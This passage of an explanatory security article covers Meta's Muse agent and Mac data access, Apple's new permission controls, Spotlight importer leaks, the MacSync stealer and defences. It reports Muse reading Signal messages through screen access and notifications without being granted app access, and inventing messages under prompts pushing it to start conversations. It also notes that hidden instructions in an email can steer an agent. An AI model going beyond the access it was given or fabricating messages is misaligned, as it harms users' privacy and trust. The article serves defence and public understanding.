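Meta denied the allegation. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said Muse can read messages only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector in the app. *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (IT之家, 2026) also reports a more technical reply from David Singleton, an executive in Meta's AI division. He said that the Messages options stay greyed out until the user grants Full Disk Access, that the user must confirm the grant in the Mac's own settings, and that Muse then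 restarts. In his view, even a bug in Muse could not get past the system's protection.

Other developers tested that last claim. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, added test code to his own Mac app, which, like Muse, is not sandboxed. Without Full Disk Access, macOS stopped the app from opening the Messages database. He then tried to reach the database by controlling another app that had the permission, and macOS showed a prompt that Aten would have noticed. The developer Jeff Johnson also tried to reproduce Aten's experience and concluded that if Muse had uploaded the database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

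Aten's account doesn't rule this out. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, reads a follow-up article as suggesting that Aten turned the permission on and later off, though Aten doesn't say so outright. Aten says he declined to connect Messages but later found the connection enabled in Muse's settings.

Given the test results, it is unlikely that Muse bypassed macOS's protections to reach the database. The tests can't show whether the Messages connector turned itself on, because Meta's app controls that switch. Once a user grants Full Disk Access, macOS will let the app open the database even if the app's own switch is off, so the user has to trust Meta to respect that setting.

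Muse could also see messages without using the database. In November, the Reuters article *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) described internal posts by Meta employees. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, although she hadn't given it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse could read notifications by default on Android phones.

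Reuters repeated the Signal case with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, on three kinds of device. Constantin (2026), in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*, gives the results:

| Device | Could Muse read Signal messages? | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Yes | Permission to read notifications |
| Mac | Yes | Apple's accessibility and screenshot tools |
| iPhone | No | None found |

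Signal's encryption protects a message between devices, but the message has to be readable on the screen. Stone may be right that Muse's Messages feature needs Full Disk Access, but the Mac result suggests that an app that can read the screen could see a conversation without opening any database. The test used Signal, and nobody has shown that this happened to Aten.

In other posts, Muse added two bank balances to a chat about fishing weather and offered to message the seller of a coffee table about a conversation that wasn't the user's. Reuters couldn't establish whether Muse was exposing other people's data or making it up. A member of Meta's AI team told colleagues that built-in prompts pushed the agent to start conversations and it seemed to invent messages in response. Meta called the cases isolated incidents and said many were hallucinations it had fixed.

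If that explanation is right, fewer people lost data than the posts suggest, but real leaks are also harder to find. A user who sees a message from an apparent stranger can't easily tell whether a real person wrote it.

### An AI app as a target

An app with this much access is an attractive target for same-user malware, just as Spotlight's indexing worker is.

Meta had promoted Muse's security, citing an isolated virtual machine, a monitoring system called Sentinel and rewards of up to $300,000 for people who report flaws (Waichulis, 2026, *Security Bite*). Wardle, who found one of the Spotlight leaks, soon found a flaw in Muse's Mac app that let other software on the same Mac redirect the user's dictated requests to an attacker's server. The attacker could then hear the requests and obtain the token that identifies the user's Muse account.

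Wardle said it was trivial to turn Muse into "the ultimate backdoor", according to an article by the security company Malwarebytes that Tsai quotes. The flaw didn't require a weakness in macOS. Apple can fix its own indexing worker but not another company's agent, and users may install several such agents.

### Apple's new limits on access

On 2 October 2026, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access so that granting it would take "very explicit user action". It said some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding it, and that AI agents would increase the risk. Apple named no company, but Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (2026) linked the decision to complaints about Muse.

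Apple also pointed out that a messaging app's data includes messages from people who never agreed to share them. Heer answers that Apple's iCloud backups have a similar problem. By default, they include the user's Messages history in a form Apple can decrypt. A user can turn on stronger encryption, but the other person in the conversation may not have.

The details came on 16 November, in a test version of macOS 27.3. When a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button now offers a choice of folders. To grant access to everything, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of data separately and enter a password (Tsai, 2026, *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*).

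Apple also split a second broad permission, which covered the screen reading that Muse used with Signal. In macOS 27.2, one switch let an app "monitor your keyboard, track websites, record your screen" and control any other app. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) explains that version 27.3 reserves one part for assistive technology. The other part is for automation, and the user can limit it to certain apps, such as Mail but not Messages. A menu bar indicator shows when one app is controlling another.

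These changes address Tsai's complaint that access was all or nothing, but some gaps remain:

- Permissions that users granted earlier stay in force, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*. Someone who gave Muse full access in September has to remove it by hand.
- An app still can't tell macOS which folders it needs. It has to explain this to the user, who may choose too many.
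- The user can't grant permission to read files without also granting permission to change them.

A narrower permission limits how much an app can read, but not what it sends to its maker. An agent with access only to Mail can still receive hidden instructions in an email.

### Should rival assistants get Siri's access in Europe?

In the European Union, Apple faces the opposite pressure, because the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, requires some large digital platforms to open features to competitors. Apple said in June 2026 that Siri AI would not launch on iPhones or iPads in the EU, because the law would force it to give rival assistants the same deep access to users' data. Siri AI would still run on Macs there.

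Apple cited security researchers in support of its position, and it says its design limits risks that a rival's might not. The problems with Muse, a rival assistant that had broad access on the Mac, give this argument some weight. Users were unsure what they had agreed to, and a researcher quickly found a way for other software to exploit the app. The attempt to read Signal messages failed only on the iPhone.

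The argument against Apple is that its rules also protect Siri from competition. Heer points out that on macOS 27, Siri can use data from other apps unless the user excludes them, while a rival starts with no access and has to ask for it. A better assistant could lose to Siri for that reason alone. He doubts that protecting Siri is Apple's motive, but thinks a lack of competition helps explain why Siri was poor for a decade. He worries that the companies the European Commission calls "gatekeepers" will use privacy and security to hold off rivals.

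Apple's security argument is strongest against giving rivals raw files, as Full Disk Access does. A rival could instead send a query and receive only the matching items, as apps already do with their own content in Core Spotlight. Apple could let the user choose which apps' data the rival may search, and could record each query. Without this option, developers who need a little data ask for all of it, as with Tsai's spam filter.

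With a query system, Apple would still have to trust a rival assistant with the results. The assistant could retrieve all the indexed data a few items at a time, and Apple would have to set limits that prevented this without making the assistant worse than Siri at answering ordinary questions. Prompt injection would remain a problem for every assistant, including Apple's.

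## How serious is the risk, and what reduces it?

For most people, a leak from a search index is currently a smaller danger than malware that tricks them into handing over their files. Researchers have demonstrated several index leaks, but there seems to be no public evidence that criminals have used one. People whose movements or contacts would interest a determined attacker have more reason to worry, because an index can reveal both.

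### How Sploitlight got a score of 5.5

Sploitlight, the Spotlight vulnerability that Microsoft disclosed in 2025, has a severity score of 5.5 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page classes scores from 4.0 to 6.9 as medium.

An analyst scores a flaw by answering eight questions about it. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-31199* (2025) records the answers for Sploitlight, and CVSS assigns a number to most of them.

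| Question | Answer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the attack start? | On the device | 0.55 |
| How complex is it? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What rights does the attacker need first? | None | 0.85 |
| Does a user have to do something? | Yes | 0.62 |
| Does the harm spread beyond the flawed component? | No | Selects the formula |
| How much confidentiality is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| Can the attacker change data? | No | 0 |
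| Can the attacker stop the system working? | No | 0 |

The first four numbers measure how easy the attack is, and the last three measure the harm. The formula also has two constants, 8.22 and 6.42:

Ease of attack: 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.83

Harm: 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

Total: 1.83 + 3.60 = 5.43, which CVSS rounds up to 5.5

The analyst presumably based the fourth answer on the user having to start the malware, although Sploitlight needs no click once the malware is running. Someone could instead assume that the malware is already running with an ordinary user's rights and needs nothing more from the user. The score would still be 5.5, because CVSS gives 0.62 for those rights and 0.85 for no interaction, which are the same two numbers swapped.

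### What the score leaves out

"High" is the highest confidentiality rating in this formula, so once a flaw has that rating, more revealing data can't raise its score. A flaw that is exploited from the device and only exposes data scores at most 6.2, whether the attacker gets a folder of invoices or a record of someone's movements over ten years.

CVSS doesn't count data synced from the user's other devices either, although Microsoft considered Sploitlight more severe than the TCC bypasses it had found earlier partly because of that data. The fifth CVSS question comes closest to covering it. AKAOMA's *CVE-2025-31199 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2025) takes the answer given to mean that the exploit stays within the flawed component. An analyst could argue that it doesn't, since a fault in logging exposed files that TCC was protecting. Changing that answer would raise the score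 to 6.3, which is still medium.

The 5.5 is also a score for everyone. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* calls it a base score and provides separate metrics that an organisation can use to adjust it. Suppose a newspaper decides that confidentiality is especially important on its reporters' Macs. CVSS then multiplies the 0.56 by 1.5:

Harm: 6.42 × 0.84 = 5.39

Total: 1.83 + 5.39 = 7.22, which rounds up to 7.3

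That score is high, even though the flaw and the Mac model are the same. An administrator who sorts updates by base score alone would not see it.

OpenCVE lists a predicted chance of exploitation below 1%. This is separate from the base score, which doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

### Has anyone used an index leak in a real attack?

The records for Sploitlight list no known attacks, but they don't rule them out. OpenCVE includes an assessment from 30 May 2025 that found no exploitation. Microsoft published the details of the flaw two months later, so the assessment is weak evidence about what happened once attackers could read them. The flaw was still not on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities when OpenCVE updated its page in April 2026. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-23205* (2025), last updated that December, states only that no information is available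 about real incidents.

MacRumors' *macOS Spotlight Vulnerability Discovered by Microsoft* states that nobody ever exploited the flaw, because Apple fixed it before Microsoft disclosed it. The fix doesn't rule out earlier exploitation, since an attacker could have found the flaw independently, and Fitzl says he had been reporting leaks of this kind to Apple for years.

People still on macOS 14 seem to have gone about three months with a published attack and no fix, so the timing was less tidy than MacRumors suggests. Apple released the fixed version, macOS 14.8.2, in November 2025, but the public record didn't list it as fixed until April 2026.

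Malware has exploited other ways around TCC. Ashenbrenner, Bradley and Saljooki (2021) describe one they found in use before Apple had patched it, in *Zero-Day TCC bypass discovered in XCSSET malware*. The bypass could give malware Full Disk Access or permission to record the screen without asking the user. The flaw is on the US list of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to GCVE's *CVE-2021-30713*.

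An attacker with a choice would prefer the 2021 flaw to an importer leak, because the flaw gave the malware the permission itself, with no need for a slow covert channel. This may partly explain why importer leaks haven't turned up in real attacks. Another possibility is that few people have looked, since Microsoft didn't publish its advice on hunting for them until November 2025.

### What data-stealing malware takes now

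MacSync is a current example of Mac malware that steals data for profit. *New version of MacSync hits macOS users* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the malware first appeared in 2024 or 2025, and that researchers at the security company Kaspersky found a new version in September 2026 that also installs a backdoor.

Huntress' *Fake Claude Install Guide Leads to MacSync Stealer and RAT* reconstructs an infection from July 2026. The victim searched Google for how to install Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on a Mac and clicked an advertisement. The ad led to a shared conversation on the real Claude website, under the attacker's chosen name, "Apple Support". The conversation told the victim to paste a command into Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, and none of these steps required a software flaw.

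Two security companies have published lists of what MacSync collects. The lists in Microsoft's *Hunting MacSync Stealer infrastructure through behavioral pivots* (2026) and Huntress' account largely agree:

- passwords, cookies and history from web browsers
- the keychain, where macOS stores passwords
- cryptocurrency wallets, including about 21 desktop apps
- keys for company servers and cloud services
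- the Apple Notes database
- documents in the desktop, documents and downloads folders

Huntress also found that it takes logged-in Telegram sessions. Neither list mentions a search index or the Photos databases.

Notes, for example, donates its contents to Core Spotlight, so a thief could in principle look for them in the index, but MacSync copies the Notes database itself and gets every note in full. Most of the other items on the list are things a criminal can spend, sell or log in with. A record of where someone took photographs is harder to turn into money, unless that person is of particular interest to the thief.

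On Windows, data-stealing malware such as Lumma has mostly targeted browser passwords, cookies and wallets. Beaumont's 2024 test showed that common malware could also steal data from the first version of Recall. It is unclear whether any criminal group has adapted its malware to the redesigned version.

### Does malware need an index leak?

The argument against worrying about index leaks is that an attacker with software on the device has easier ways to get data. The MacSync malware is a good example. On its first run, it steals nothing but shows a message that Full Disk Access is required, with a padlock icon copied from macOS, and then opens the relevant page of the system settings. Once the user grants access and reopens Terminal, the malware runs again and can read whatever files it targets. Exploiting an importer leak would have been slower and exposed less data.

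MacSync's developers also built a small separate program just to get permission to record the screen. They named it "Screen Recording" so that the pop-up would look like a system message.

But all this effort also shows that TCC gets in the way. Without consent checks, the malware could have started copying files at once. Instead it had to ask the user for access, and a refusal would have kept the protected files out of its reach. Huntress notes that without Full Disk Access, the theft would have set off a series of pop-ups that the user could decline. An importer leak is dangerous because it works even if the user refuses access.

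Both arguments are right, but about different victims. A criminal who infects thousands of Macs can ignore everyone who refuses, because enough people agree. Someone who wants one journalist's location history can't ignore a refusal and may have only one chance before the journalist becomes suspicious, so a silent leak is much more useful to that attacker.

Apple has been making it harder to trick people into giving malware access to their data. It added a warning about pasted commands in macOS 26.4 and is testing new Full Disk Access controls for macOS 27.3. If fewer people fall for tricks like MacSync's, ordinary criminals will have more reason to look for flaws they can exploit without the user's consent.

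### What users can do

| Measure | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Install updates promptly | A restart, and sometimes hours or days of reindexing after a major upgrade | Closes only the leaks that the maker knows about |
| Exclude folders from Spotlight | Searches no longer find their contents | The original files stay where they are |
| Exclude apps from Siri | Siri can't use their data in its answers | Applies to a whole app, and doesn't protect the app's own database |
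| Remove Full Disk Access from apps | Backup and security tools may stop working | Can't retrieve what an app has already copied |
| Leave Recall off | No searchable history of the screen | A friend's PC may still record a shared chat |

Of these measures, updating gives the most protection for the effort, and it works better on the latest version of macOS. The delay in fixes for macOS 14 is a reason to upgrade rather than rely on fixes for an old version.

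Excluding a folder should normally keep Spotlight from processing it, but is less certain to stop malware that specifically requests the import of a file there. Exclusion is therefore a reasonable way to reduce what the index contains, but it shouldn't be the only protection for important data.

Mac users reviewing Full Disk Access should check whether Terminal is on the list. MacSync asks the user to grant Terminal this permission, so a victim may see only a familiar Apple app on the list and not suspect anything. Some programmers need Terminal to have this access, but most other people can remove it and notice no difference.

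The paste warning in macOS 26.4 blocks only commands that macOS recognises as suspicious, and explains that scammers often supply such instructions through websites, chat agents or phone calls. A simpler protection is to avoid pasting any command from a web page into Terminal without understanding it, even if the page is on a well-known company's site.

### What administrators can do

#### Watching for hostile importers

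An organisation can monitor its Macs for signs of an importer attack. Microsoft published advice on this in November 2025, on the grounds that attackers would try variants after Apple had patched the original flaw. It recommends looking for several things:

- **Someone running an importer by hand.** Developers do this to test an importer. An accountant has no obvious reason to.
- **Unusual bursts of indexing.** Administrators first need to record what is normal for their Macs, so that a new importer's activity stands out on a timeline.
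- **Access to protected data.** Labelling importer activity by the kind of data involved, such as photos or downloads, makes unexpected access easier to notice.
- **Unsigned importers.** These deserve more attention if they appear around the same time as an installer or an attempt to gain extra rights.

Each signal has an innocent explanation or a way around it. Attackers can sign their importers, and they don't need to run them by hand if they are willing to wait for Spotlight to process a file normally. A single small file won't cause a noticeable burst of activity, and an upgrade to macOS 27 will cause a large one on every Mac even when there is no attack.

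The main cost is staff time. Suppose a company has 2,000 Macs and the alert for unusual indexing goes off by mistake once every 200 days on each:

2,000 ÷ 200 = 10 false alarms a day

Ten false alarms a day, at 15 minutes each, would take someone two and a half hours to investigate. A small organisation might do better to check only for unsigned importers, which should be rare.

Microsoft says it has updated Defender, its security product, to detect suspicious importer installations and suspicious indexing of sensitive folders. This saves customers from building their own alerts, but Microsoft hasn't published how often the detection is wrong.

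#### Why the standard folders aren't enough

Watching the two standard folders for importers, one for the user and one for the whole Mac, can miss a new importer. Wardle points out that an attacker can easily avoid both folders by putting the importer inside an app, where macOS will still find it. If the photo-renaming tool came with a hostile importer, nothing new would appear in either folder.

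Legitimate apps also contain importers, so an administrator can't treat every importer inside an app as hostile. Comparing the importers currently registered with macOS against an earlier list is more reliable. Wardle's tool KnockKnock has listed importers, including third-party ones, since around 2015. However, this comparison will miss an importer that arrives, copies a file and disappears between two checks.

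#### Blocking access to the files

North Pole Security recommends two rules for Santa, a Mac security tool that can control which programs open which files. One rule stops programs from adding anything to the importer folders. The other allows only named programs to open the Apple Intelligence database. The company sells software for managing such rules, so it has an interest in recommending them, but the approach is sensible because it doesn't depend on knowing which covert channel an attacker will use.

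The first rule causes little disruption, since North Pole Security says very few legitimate apps need to install importers, and administrators can make exceptions for those that do. By Wardle's reasoning, though, the rule won't stop an importer that stays inside an app.

The second rule covers that case only if the permitted programs exclude Spotlight's indexing worker and any importer running in it. Blocking the worker could affect searches that rely on the database, and administrators would need to test for this after each macOS update.

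#### Turning features off

Administrators can also disable features by policy. Windows has a setting that prevents staff from using Recall, and Apple's management tools can turn off Siri and several Apple Intelligence features. Disabling Recall is the most complete protection against snapshot theft, because a PC that never saves snapshots has none to steal. But staff lose the feature, and some may switch to an outside AI app that the company controls even less.

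Turning off the assistant is a weaker remedy on a Mac. It removes some cached summaries and some ways for data to leave, but Spotlight still runs importers and Photos still keeps its own databases.

#### Watching what leaves

Data stolen from an index has to leave the device, and monitoring that catches other data theft can catch this too. Blocking known hostile servers works poorly. Microsoft linked the MacSync malware to more than 30 domains, which its operators changed frequently. The malware's sequence of actions changed much less. It gathered sensitive files, packed them into an archive, uploaded the archive in pieces and then deleted it. Microsoft therefore recommends looking for that sequence.

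This kind of monitoring is better at catching MacSync, which sends out an archive of wallets and documents large enough to notice, than at catching a careful attacker who uses an importer to steal a small amount of data. The coordinates of a few hundred photos, for example, would fit in a few kilobytes.

### What app developers can do

A developer decides what an app donates to the index, and the safest approach is to donate only what someone would need to find an item. A banking app could donate "March statement" and leave out the transactions. The user could still ask for the statement and open it in the app, but a search for a particular shop would fail. For passwords, one-time codes and medical notes, even the title may be too sensitive to donate.

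A developer asked in *Spotlight semantic index & entity schemas* whether content that normally stays on a server must exist on the device before Siri can find it, and received no reply. If it must, making that content searchable puts a new copy of it on every user's phone.

Core Spotlight lets an app delete one item, a named group of items or everything it has donated, and set an item's expiration date. It has no documented setting to hide a single field of an item from Siri, so a developer who wants to hide a field has to leave it out of the donation.

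Developers can use the same tools to separate accounts on a shared device. If an app puts each account's items in their own group, it can delete that group when the person signs out. Developers shouldn't assume that the system does this automatically. The developer on the forum also asked how quickly the index reflects changes. Until Apple explains this, developers can request a deletion but can't promise users when all the data will be gone.

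### What system designers can change

Users and administrators can only work around a product's design. The changes in this table would address the causes of the risk, and some products already include some of them.

| Change | Where it exists now | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only signed or user-approved importers | No confirmed example; macOS only shows an alert | Signed malware and users who approve it |
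| Let importers return only fixed fields | Not in Spotlight | Signals through timing or processor load |
| Refuse requests unless the sender is on a list | Android's Private Compute Core | Leaks from programs on the list |
| Keep decrypted content in protected processes | Recall, for searching but not for display | Screenshots and imitated clicks |
| Store less, for less time | Recall's filters; expiry dates in Core Spotlight | Whatever the system still stores |

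#### Signing and approval

Bar Or and colleagues found that signature checks were missing, and Wardle proposed notarisation. Requiring either would make a hostile importer harder to produce and let Apple block it on every Mac by revoking the developer's certificate. It would also inconvenience people who write importers for their own use.

A signing requirement wouldn't keep out every attacker. Microsoft has described MacSync's shift towards signed code, so at least some criminals can already sign their malware. User approval has a weakness that MacSync already exploits, because a person who grants Full Disk Access to Terminal on request would probably approve an importer too. Approval would still involve the user, which the current alert doesn't reliably do. Wardle notes that real malware has since used his method of stopping the process that displays the alert.

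#### Importers that can only return fields

A stricter design would give an importer the contents of one file and accept only a fixed set of fields in return, such as the title, author, date and text. The importer couldn't write to the log, post a notification or open a connection, because its environment wouldn't offer those functions. Firefox has run some of its font and spelling libraries under similar restrictions since 2021, so the technique is practical in widely used software.

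This would close the channels used in every importer leak whose method is public. A hostile importer could still leak data by processing some files quickly and others slowly, as Lampson foresaw, but that is a much harder way to copy a database. It could also add stolen contents to the index through the text field, so Spotlight would have to hide that entry from any program without permission to read the original file.

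Apple would have to persuade developers to rewrite their importers, and developers would find crashes harder to investigate without a log. Apple could allow logging only on a developer's own test machine.

Apple could also make a simpler change and stop offering certain files to outside importers. Few people use Spotlight to search for text inside the Photos app's internal database, for example. Wardle had difficulty getting macOS 26 to index that file, which suggests that Apple may already have moved in this direction, for whatever reason.

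#### Keeping less

Deleting snapshots sooner limits the damage from leaks that nobody has found yet. In the earlier example, Recall saved 1,000 snapshots a day and kept them for 90 days. Keeping them for a week would reduce the store from 90,000 snapshots to 7,000. But the user could no longer find a page from last month, which is what many people want the feature for.

A smaller store is also faster to steal. At the assumed limit of ten snapshots per second, malware could copy all 7,000 in under 12 minutes, within a single 15-minute sign-in, whereas the larger store would take ten sign-ins. A shorter history should therefore come with a tighter limit on requests. A person browsing a timeline might look at a few hundred snapshots in a session, so a limit of 500 per sign-in would rarely interrupt them, and malware would need 14 sign-ins to copy the week's snapshots.
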